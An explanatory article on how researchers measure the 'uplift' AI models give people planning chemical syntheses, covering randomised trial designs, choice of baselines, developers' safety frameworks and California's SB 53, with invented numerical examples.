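# Measuring How Much AI Models Help People Plan Chemical Syntheses

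## What does it mean for an AI model to help someone plan a synthesis?

In research on artificial intelligence, uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance, relative to a stated alternative. In chemistry, uplift studies test whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helps people plan how to make a compound more than other tools do, usually a search engine. AI developers and government institutes care about this mainly because a model that helps a student plan how to make a painkiller might also help someone else plan how to make a chemical weapon. The method comes from medical trials. The name is newer, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer because some studies find that access to a model does not improve performance.

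### Routes and plans

A synthesis route is an ordered series of reactions leading from available starting materials to a target compound. Aspirin is a simple example, and one route used in teaching starts from oil of wintergreen. The first reaction splits the oil's main component to give salicylic acid, and the second attaches a small cluster of atoms, called an acetyl group, to that acid to make aspirin. The order matters because the first reaction uses an alkali, which would strip off the acetyl group if the student had attached it first. A student can also buy salicylic acid and skip the first reaction, so even aspirin has more than one correct plan.

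Planning a synthesis is the work done on paper, which includes choosing starting materials and reactions, putting the reactions in order, working out quantities, and deciding how to purify the product and check that it is the right compound. Chemists often plan backwards, asking which simpler compound could turn into the target in one step, then repeating the question for that compound until they reach something they can buy.

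Carrying out the plan takes other skills, such as measuring, heating, filtering and noticing when a mixture looks wrong. A student with a faultless plan for aspirin can still lose half the crystals by accident, and good lab technique can't rescue a plan that was never going to work. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,078 chemistry tasks for AI models, puts synthesis planning and experimental execution in separate families of tasks. A study that scores written plans measures only planning, and whether better plans make success at the bench more likely has to be tested separately.

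### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Suppose a student plans a synthesis of aspirin with a model's help, and an expert gives the plan 7 out of 10. That score alone isn't evidence that the model helped, since the student might have scored 7 without it. The uplift for that student is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score with the model and Y(0) is the score the same student would have earned without it on the same task and the same day.

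Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes, and nobody ever observes both. Once the student has written the plan with the model, nobody can score the plan the student would have written without it. Having the student repeat the task without the model does not reveal that score, because the student has already solved the problem.

Researchers therefore estimate the average difference instead of each person's. The mean of the individual differences equals the difference between the two means, so each mean can come from a different group of people. The invented scores below illustrate this for four students.

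| Student | Score without the model | Score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | +2 |

No real study could fill in this table, because researchers would have only one score from each row. If they randomly chose A and C to use the model, the mean score would be 7 with the model and 4.5 without it, an estimated uplift of 2.5. If they chose A and B instead, the estimate would be 0.5, and if they chose C and D, it would be 3.5. There are six ways to pick two students out of four, and the six estimates average exactly 2, the true uplift. An estimate from one random draw can be far off in a group this small, but random assignment does not bias it in either direction. Larger groups tend to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

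Letting the students choose whether to use the model would spoil this comparison, because those who chose it might be the confident ones, who would have done well without it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, lists removing such selection as usually the main advantage of random assignment. Random assignment balances the groups on unmeasured factors as well as measured ones.

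Student C did worse with the model, which the average of +2 hides. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the ordinary statistical term "treatment effect" covers gains, losses and no change, while "uplift" presupposes a gain. They also found leading AI organisations using "uplift" in conflicting ways. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human participants. The comparison group works without the model but may use other help, and the size of the uplift depends on what that help is.

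### Differences and ratios

Once a study has a mean for the assisted group and a mean for the comparison group, researchers can subtract one from the other or divide one by the other. The two calculations can leave very different impressions. Take two invented tasks, scored by the share of people who produce a workable plan:

| Task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
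| Hard | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| Easier | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 1.1 |

In both rows, four more people in every hundred succeed. A headline could truthfully report that the model tripled the success rate on the hard task, and a reader might not guess that 94 percent of people still failed. But the difference alone doesn't show that success on the hard task was rare and is now three times as common, which may be the fact that matters where a single success could be catastrophic.

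Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favour the ratio. They argue that because it has no units, it allows comparison between studies that score different things. It is also easy for non-specialists to understand, since 1 means no effect and 5 means a fivefold improvement. But the comparison between studies works only for scales with a true zero. If a plan improves from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is numbered from 1 to 11, the scores become 3 and 5, and the ratio falls to 1.7 for the same improvement.

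The ratio also has no finite value when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the divisor is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a useful sign that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. In a small study, that sign could easily be false. If 2 percent of people can do a task unaided, a group of 30 will contain no successes about 55 percent of the time, and one success in the assisted group is then enough to make the ratio infinite.

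Whether an effect counts as worrying can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used differences and required a gain of at least 10 percent of the scale as well as statistical significance. A rise from 1 to 6 percent would be too small to qualify, but its ratio is 6, above the 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. A rise from 40 to 55 percent would meet the size requirement with a ratio of only about 1.4.

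Medical researchers have met the same problem, and their guidelines recommend reporting both figures. Ratios tend to vary less between populations with different starting risks, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), but reporting them alone makes it easy to overstate an effect when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026) cites reviews in which only 8 to 20 percent of trials followed the advice to report both.

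The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described a biology study in which non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines odds as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. To use two invented starting rates, if 10 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to a success rate of 34 percent, or 3.4 times as high. If 40 percent had succeeded, it would correspond to 76 percent, or 1.9 times as high. Reading "4.7 times the odds" as "4.7 times as likely" therefore overstates the effect, and overstates it more when the task is easier.

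### Three kinds of evidence

Comparing groups of people is slow and expensive, and much of the published evidence on models and chemistry comes from other methods. In an issue brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew its main distinction between methods that test the model itself and controlled studies that measure its effect on people. The same distinction applies to chemistry. Methods that test the model include fixed sets of questions and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from it.

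**Tests of the model alone.** A common example is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Such a test is inexpensive, and researchers can repeat it on every new model. It can show what a model's answers contain, but it can't measure uplift because no person takes part. The same facts may be easy to find with a web search, or the user may not know what to ask or when to distrust the reply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses a model called Beam, acknowledges that a higher score on this benchmark does not by itself demonstrate any operational ability with chemical weapons.

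Harder tests narrow the gap but don't close it. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which PhD holders scored 48 percent. By 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions of this type. Liu and colleagues gave 14 models access to 75 pieces of specialised chemistry software and had them produce routes and protocols. The best model scored 0.545 overall, and synthesis planning was one of the two hardest areas. This test measures what a model can do by itself, but a person working with the model might do better, by catching its mistakes, or worse, by ignoring good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift studies that compare people alone with people using the model to add the model alone as a third condition, so that researchers can tell whether people are collaborating with the model or copying it.

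In an **expert review**, a specialist reads the model's answers, or works with the model for a while, and judges how useful it is. For example, Google asked specialists whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. Expert review can expose errors and omissions that a multiple-choice test would miss, and it can show that a model is able to give a particular piece of dangerous help. But the expert has to estimate, rather than measure, how well someone would do without the model.

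Anthropic published ratings of this sort, which it called uplift, in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts scored the model from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, we can't tell whether the model was uneven or the experts applied different standards. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. An expert may therefore get more out of the model than a novice would, but may also need it less.

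Only a comparison of people with and without the model estimates uplift directly, and its result can contradict other evidence. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists judged the model's instruction to be expert-level or better in 69 percent of the chemistry cases. But when graders scored all the plans without knowing which had involved the model, the study found no material uplift in chemistry, meaning no improvement large and certain enough to pass a threshold fixed in advance. This does not rule out an effect. Both results can be true, because excellent instruction adds little if the internet-only group can reach a similar plan by searching, or if users fail to turn the instruction into a better plan.

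A direct estimate of uplift applies only to one model, one group of participants and one set of tasks, and testing a new model means recruiting new people. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, whose median size was 110 participants. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on the single pathway a study tested does not rule out uplift on others. Another expected complete newcomers to AI to show little uplift because they did not yet know how to use the tool, and thought the same people might succeed six months later.

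### Why safety assessments ask about uplift

Some developers' safety rules compare a model's help with what people could do without it. For CBRN weapons, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at expert-level instruction that gives a non-expert "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research". Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. The reasoning is that alarming text adds little danger if it only repeats a library book, and that a model could guide a beginner past a series of small obstacles without writing anything shocking.

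The same concern limits what researchers publish. From a full set of test tasks and the scoring guide, a reader could learn which steps matter and what a correct answer looks like. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason, and three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published because of security or commercial restrictions. It is harder to justify leaving out details that would not help anyone make a weapon. One of the interviewees complained that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to describe their methods and to print one sample question from each benchmark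 with the hazardous parts removed. For details too sensitive to publish, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in restricted registries, where independent reviewers could check a design before anyone collects data.

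## What should AI-assisted planning be compared with?

Someone who can't use a new AI model might use a search engine, an older model or a chemist's advice instead. Researchers have to choose which of these to compare the model with, and each choice gives a different counterfactual baseline, which is the result the same kind of person would achieve with a stated set of other tools but without the new model. In the invented example below, novices plan the synthesis of an everyday compound, and those who use a new model along with the web score 60 out of 100 on average.

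| What novices would use instead | Average score | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of a fixed past year | 30 | +30 |
| Today's web without AI | 50 | +10 |
| Today's web and the best open-weight model | 58 | +2 |
| Today's web and a chemist's advice | 70 | −10 |

Every figure in the last column is correct. Of the 30-point uplift over old tools, 20 points now come from improvements in the web alone, and another 8 were already available from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The new model adds only the remaining 2 points. If the developer had set a threshold of 10 points, the new model would easily pass it against old tools, only just reach it against today's web, and fall well short against the open-weight model.

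In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the control condition from the baseline. The control condition is the comparison group inside a study. A baseline is a reference point for judging the size of an uplift, including across studies and over time. A study with one control group can therefore be relevant to several baselines, but it measures only one of them. The practitioners they interviewed said control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had human experts or alternative software.

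The choice of comparison also affects how many people a study needs. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the uplift at the 5 percent significance level. They would need about 7 people in each group to detect an uplift of 30 points, 63 to detect 10 points, and 1,570 to detect 2 points. Halving the uplift quadruples the number needed. The comparison with an open-weight model may be the most relevant for a release decision, but few studies are large enough to make it.

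### What each baseline can answer

A baseline from a fixed past year shows how much more people can do now than they could then. Results from different years remain comparable, at least in principle, because they share the same reference point. But this baseline is hard to measure. Researchers in 2026 can't recruit people who have only the tools of 2021, so they would have to block every newer paper, website and program. They could use scores from an old study, but only if it had used the same task and similar people. If the assisted group also had today's web, comparing its score with an old one would, in the example, credit the model with 20 points that came from the web. A fair test would restrict both groups to the old tools and give one of them the model as well.

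A comparison with today's internet, without AI, is easier to arrange. Both groups search the same web but only one also has the model, so the difference between their results measures what AI adds to ordinary research. However, most people who want help from AI can choose from several models, so someone denied one model would rarely go back to searching by hand.

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a baseline of all public tools, including existing AI, is closer to what people would have without that model. Its weakness is that it can get worse as well as better, because companies can withdraw a chatbot, restrict who may use it or make it refuse more requests. This can happen even during a study. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues planned an experiment around publicly available models and then saw many more refusals from what was nominally the same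 model.

The best open-weight model is a more stable baseline because its developer can't recall downloaded copies, so researchers can use the same version for the whole study. The baseline still rises as new open-weight models arrive, such as Reflection's Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*). The comparison is fair only if researchers put equal effort into getting good work out of both models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better methods may draw out more. This applies to the baseline model too. If researchers carefully configure the new model but run the baseline on its default settings, part of the measured uplift will come from the configuration.

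Researchers can use chemists as a baseline in two ways. They can give novices a chemist to consult, which tests whether the model could replace an adviser, or they can ask chemists to write their own plans, which shows how far assisted novices are from expert performance. Only the comparison with an adviser estimates uplift, because both groups are novices. In the table, novices using the new model score 10 points lower than novices advised by a chemist, but this offers little reassurance because few novices can consult a chemist at any hour, and a chemist might become suspicious and stop helping. OpenAI's framework describes the concern in biology and chemistry partly as wider "access to expert knowledge", and a model can widen access without matching an expert.

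The uplift over one baseline can sometimes limit how large the uplift over another could be. If extra tools never make people worse on average, then adding an open-weight model to the comparison group can't increase the uplift. A true uplift of 3 points over the AI-free web would therefore mean at most 3 points over the web and an open-weight model together. An uplift of 30 points over the web could still shrink to almost nothing with this second baseline, because existing models might already provide nearly all of it. The assumption about extra tools can fail, since some people do worse with a model's help.

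### How developers word the comparison

OpenAI uses a fixed year as its baseline. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That was before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. The year alone doesn't exclude AI completely, because programmers could already pay to use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The framework is more explicit about excluding frontier AI when it explains which risks the company tracks. A risk must be "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not possible with existing tools, for example those of 2021, "without access to frontier AI". An outcome can qualify because AI makes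 it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less capable person.

"Unlimited" access to the old tools is a demanding standard. A participant with one day to search does not have unlimited access, so a timed trial may underestimate what a patient person could do with those tools and overestimate the uplift from AI.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the 2021 wording. It sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers, and the comparison changes between them. Tier 1 includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a year. Tier 2 uses the 2021 test. Its examples also include a comparison with human experts, describing help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a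 non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. A model that adds little to today's search engines but a great deal to the tools of 2021 could fit both tiers.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. The announcement covered cybersecurity, monitoring and the training of more capable models, but did not mention the 2021 baseline.

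Amazon compares its models with what is currently available. Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the test is whether a model may give actors material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Read literally, "existing tools" could include other companies' AI models, and the baseline would then rise with every release. Amazon's researchers, Gupta and colleagues, used a narrower comparison. They gave standard internet search, open literature and community forums as examples of public tools, and their control group used the internet through a traditional search engine. They found no material uplift in chemistry over what people could do with a search engine. Giving the control group an existing chatbot as well would probably have lowered the estimated uplift. They did find material uplift for radiological plans, but the study can't show how much of it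 people could already have got from another model.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, which predates the company's current framework, uses a stricter standard. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally capable models on the same day, neither model uniquely enables anything, because each is an alternative to the other. Yet together the models may have made something possible that was not possible the day before.

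Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but doesn't specify what that help should be compared with. The scale its chemistry experts used for Claude Mythos 5.1 started from textbooks and a simple web search, so in practice the baseline was planning without AI.

Developers broadly agree despite these differences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. In biology, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published frameworks typically contained slight variations on the same comparative test of whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Developers who share such a test can still reach very different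 verdicts on the same model if they disagree about the alternative to compare it with, as the invented scores show.

### A baseline written into California law

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. The term covers, among other things, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident by providing expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon. The law makes an exception for information in a model's output that the public can find in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

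This exception works as a baseline. If a textbook contains the same information in much the same form, the risk from that information does not count as catastrophic risk under the Act. The exception does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model. Even an old, small open-weight model is excluded, because the Act defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and wide range of possible uses, with no minimum size.

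The law's baseline is close to today's internet without AI, while OpenAI's dates from 2021. A chemistry paper from 2025 is therefore a public source under the Act but is not part of OpenAI's baseline. The law's baseline is also not entirely free of AI. A program that only proposes chemical reactions would probably fall outside the Act's definition of a foundation model, so information from it could count as already public.

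If a person writes a web page with a chatbot's help and posts it publicly, the Act's definitions do not settle whether the source is the website or the model. They also do not explain how similar a "substantially similar form" must be. For example, a model might collect the facts needed for a plan from twenty papers and present them in one orderly answer. A developer could argue that all the information was public, while a critic could reply that no public source had presented it in that form.

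The exception also concerns information, whereas an uplift study compares what people produce. A model's answers might contain only what is in a textbook, in nearly the same words, and still improve a student's plan by pointing to the right page at the right moment. A trial would record that improvement as uplift, even if the exception covered the information. The Act does not prescribe such a trial. It fixes one part of the comparison but leaves the measurement to large developers, who must describe how they define and assess their own thresholds.

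### Marginal risk and baseline drift

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing tools. Absolute risk is the total, including the risk that was already there. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes developers' frameworks as especially valuable where marginal risk is high, meaning that a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A problem with measuring marginal risk is that each released model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared.

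Suppose novices score 50 with today's web alone. Five models then come out one after another, and each raises the score by 4 points.

| Model | Score with the model | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the fixed baseline of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 | 20 |

If developers compare each new model with the best one already available, none of the five passes the 10-point threshold, even though together they add 20 points. Compared with the fixed baseline, the third model passes it. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice water heating slowly.

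Statistical tests can also hide the drift. Suppose a separate study estimates each of the five 4-point gains with a standard error of 3 points. Each gain is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so none is statistically significant. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 3 times the square root of 5, or 6.7 points, and the combined gain of 20 points is about 3 standard errors from zero. Five reports that each found no significant uplift would together be good evidence of a large one. In practice, nobody could simply add the gains, because the participants, tasks and web content would differ between studies.

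A serious reply to this objection is that a release decision can change only what that release adds. If a company withholds the fifth model, novices can still score 66 with the fourth, so withholding it prevents a gain of only 4 points. Earlier models already provide the other 16, and counting those points against the fifth model would make its developer give up the model's possible benefits to prevent harm that other models already make possible. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. In the first example, people using today's web without AI score 20 points higher than people using the old tools, so almost any competent new model would exceed a 10-point threshold set against those tools, and the test would no longer distinguish between models.

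The reply holds for a single decision, but only if the fourth model remains available and its safeguards are no stronger than the fifth's. If the fourth model is a hosted service that refuses dangerous requests, an open-weight release of the fifth could add much more than 4 points to what a malicious user can get. Equal increases in score may also not mean equal increases in risk. If a plan had to score at least 68 to have any real chance of working, the last 4 points would matter more than the first 16. A company that made all five models can hardly treat the first four as conditions it had no part in creating.

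OpenAI's framework combines the two approaches. To judge whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that other companies' releases can't change. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, its internal advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other developers that have crossed the same thresholds. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, though the weaker those are, the lower this minimum is.

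Some developers also apply marginal reasoning to theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model less capable than one they could download for free. An August 2025 framework that METR hosts on its website exempts a model from certain protections for its parameters if a more capable open-weight model is already available.

Neither kind of baseline can replace the other. A government that wants to know how much more a novice can do than five years ago needs the 20-point figure. A company deciding whether to release the fifth model also needs the 4-point figure, and needs to know whether the fourth model will stay available. A developer could report both figures without running two full trials for every release by keeping the same task and an AI-free control group in at least some of its studies, as long as researchers can still recruit such a group.

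### When web search includes AI

An internet-only group may search the web but may not use AI models. This rule was simple when search engines returned lists of links, but since 2024 Google has also shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. A participant who types an ordinary question may read an AI-written answer without meaning to. Researchers can block the summaries, but they can't remove every page that someone wrote with a model's help. A report that describes a control group only as having "internet access" therefore leaves readers unsure how much AI-written material the group could see.

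Paskov and colleagues count the choice of control condition among the problems that AI has made too hard for the usual research methods. New models join a collection of tools that already includes some AI, rather than replacing a single older tool. People also tend to stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it. One interviewee gave the example of studies of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, who had used automatic code completion long before Copilot arrived. Chemistry students have likewise long had searchable reaction databases, so a study needs to list which tools participants may use "without AI".

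Some participants in the internet-only group will also break the rules by using an AI model. An interviewee expected this to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Cheating makes the model look less useful than it is. If a fraction *c* of the internet-only group secretly uses a comparable model and benefits as much as the group given the model, the measured uplift will be (1 − *c*) times the true uplift. With a true uplift of 10 points and 30 percent of the internet-only group cheating, the measured uplift is 7 points, so a model that should have reached a 10-point threshold falls short. AI summaries in search results also lower the measured uplift, though a brief summary probably helps less than a long conversation with a chatbot.

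Blocking chatbot websites for the internet-only group is easier than removing the effects of participants' past chatbot use. Someone who has spent a year asking a chatbot about chemistry may bring that knowledge into the group, which raises its score and shrinks the measured uplift. Someone who has stopped using search engines may now be bad at finding things with them, which lowers the group's score and increases the measured uplift. These effects can cancel out or add up, and their balance will shift from year to year. One practitioner warned that even repeating a study with the same people six months later would give results that are hard to compare with the original.

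The practitioners proposed several defences against cheating. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network, monitor what the control group uses and remove people who break the rules. They can also pay participants in a way that rewards compliance, or offer an amnesty after the study so that those who cheated can admit it and researchers can exclude their data. Removing people can bias the comparison, because those who cheated may have been the ones struggling, and the remaining control group would then look better than it should. Tight supervision works best in short sessions under controlled conditions, while a real attempt to plan a synthesis might take weeks.

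To handle differences in AI experience, they suggested testing participants' skill with AI during recruitment, balancing the groups by skill, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Training everyone makes the participants more alike, but the study then measures what trained users can do with a model rather than what novices can do.

The practitioners wanted researchers to name the tool or way of working that the model displaces, and to choose a comparison that fits the decision the results will inform. They also proposed standard sets of permitted tools for common settings, so that "internet-only" would mean the same thing across studies. For synthesis planning, a set could specify the search engine, whether its AI summaries are on, which chemistry databases participants may open and how long they have. Researchers would have to date each set and revise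 it as the tools change. They could measure how much of any change in uplift came from the revision by running the old and new sets side by side in one study.

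## How do studies separate the model's effect from skill, time and practice?

After choosing a baseline, which sets the tools the comparison group may use, researchers must decide who works with the model, who works without it, and when. These choices matter because people differ in skill and usually do better at a second attempt, with or without a model. Researchers can compare separate groups, compare the same people before and after they receive the model, or have everyone work both with and without it, varying the order between people.

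### Separate randomised groups

In a parallel-group trial, each person works in only one condition. Researchers record participants' backgrounds, randomly assign them to the model or the comparison tools, give everyone the same task and compare the groups' average scores. Both groups are new to the task and have the same amount of time, so practice and time don't account for the difference in scores. That difference estimates generative uplift, the improvement when people have the model from the start of planning.

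In a large biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. They assigned 77 people to AI models plus the web and 76 to the web alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the web-only group.

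Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. For the main analysis, the researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and counted these 25 as failures (an intention-to-treat analysis). On one task, 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among regular attenders alone, the rates were 80 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable despite its lower p-value, because people who persist for eight weeks with a chatbot may differ from people who persist without one. Since 64 people remained in each group, any such bias would have to come from differences in who left, not in how many.

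An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering people the model. If some people ignore the offer, this effect is smaller than the effect of using the model. For example, if 80 percent of the assisted group use the model and the group's average gain is 8 points, the users gained 10 points on average. This assumes that the offer had no effect on the other 20 percent and that nobody in the comparison group used a model. In their guidelines for AI trials in general, Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the estimate for users as a check.

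The main weakness of a parallel-group trial is that people vary so much. If chance puts three good chemists in one group of ten, their skill can affect the group's results more than a modest uplift from the model would. For studies with fewer than 500 people, Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring AI skill and subject knowledge first, then randomising within sets of similar people. For example, half of the people who have taken a chemistry course would get the model, as would half of those who haven't.

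### The same people before and after

A before-and-after study needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. Participants write a plan without the model and revise it with the model on another day. The study estimates how much their plans improve, which is called revisionist uplift. But people can also improve a plan by rereading it, so the invented scores below include a second group that revises its plans without the model.

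| Group | First day | Second day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the second day only | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| No model on either day | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The group without the model gained 10 points and the group with it gained 15, so the model accounts for only 5 points. Without the comparison group, researchers would have reported three times the true uplift. Subtracting one gain from the other, a method called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the model. Random assignment makes that true on average. Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon had no group that worked a second day without the model, so its estimate of revisionist uplift includes any improvement a second day would have brought anyway.

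The other 10 points can have several causes. People learn the format of the task, think about it overnight, or read something useful in between. Graders may become more lenient. If researchers recruit people because they did badly, scores can also rise through regression to the mean, since some of those people merely had a bad day. For example, if all applicants average 50, those selected average 40, and the correlation between two attempts is 0.6, the selected group's expected average on a second attempt is 44 without any help. But if participants are tired or bored on the second day, a before-and-after study will underestimate the model's effect.

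### Crossover designs

In a crossover study, every participant works both with and without the model, and half start with it while the other half finish with it. Under the same assumptions, a second day adds 10 points and the model adds 5.

| Order | First day | Second day | Score with the model minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model, then with it | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| With the model, then without it | 45 | 50 | −5 |

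The average of +15 and −5 is 5, the true uplift. The second-day improvement raises the measured uplift in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so it cancels out.

The weakness of this design is that participants keep what the model taught them, which is called carryover. If this learning adds 4 points to the second-day scores of those who start with the model, they will score 54 instead of 50. Their difference becomes −9, and the estimate falls from 5 to 3. Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments to let the first drug wear off, but a gap can't be relied on to make people forget the chemistry they learned. Setting a different compound on the second day prevents participants from reusing an answer, though they can still apply general lessons. The two compounds must also be equally hard, or each must appear equally often with and without the model. If carryover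 looks serious, researchers can discard the second day and compare the first-day scores of 45 and 40 as an ordinary parallel-group trial.

Researchers accept these complications because crossover studies need far fewer people. If the correlation between participants' two scores is *r*, a crossover study needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a parallel-group trial for the same precision. When *r* is 0.6, a crossover study with 20 people is as precise as a parallel-group trial with 100, although each person must complete two tasks.

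*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) combined two designs. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between AI and the web alone on successive tasks over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, each worked in one condition, usually on a single task. Overall, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it. Alternation removed fixed differences between the ten people, but the sequence was not random, and anything they learned from a model could help them on the next web-only task, which would make the uplift look smaller. Ten people is also a small sample, even if each answers many questions.

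### Who takes part and how hard they try

Safety researchers can't recruit the malicious users they worry about most, so the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed relied on stand-ins such as students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Cost also limits who can be recruited. One interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

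Participants can also bias the results by choosing whether to join a study and which tasks to submit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it repeated a study of experienced programmers (METR, 2026). Programmers submitted tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. By late 2025, a growing share of programmers did not want to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

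METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for returning programmers and 4 percent for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. It concluded that the study was probably missing the people and tasks with the most to gain, so the true speed-up was likely larger. A chemistry study that sets the tasks itself would prevent participants from withholding tasks, but people who depend on AI could still refuse to join. METR expects that assigning each person to one condition throughout would make refusals worse and reduce the chance of detecting an effect.

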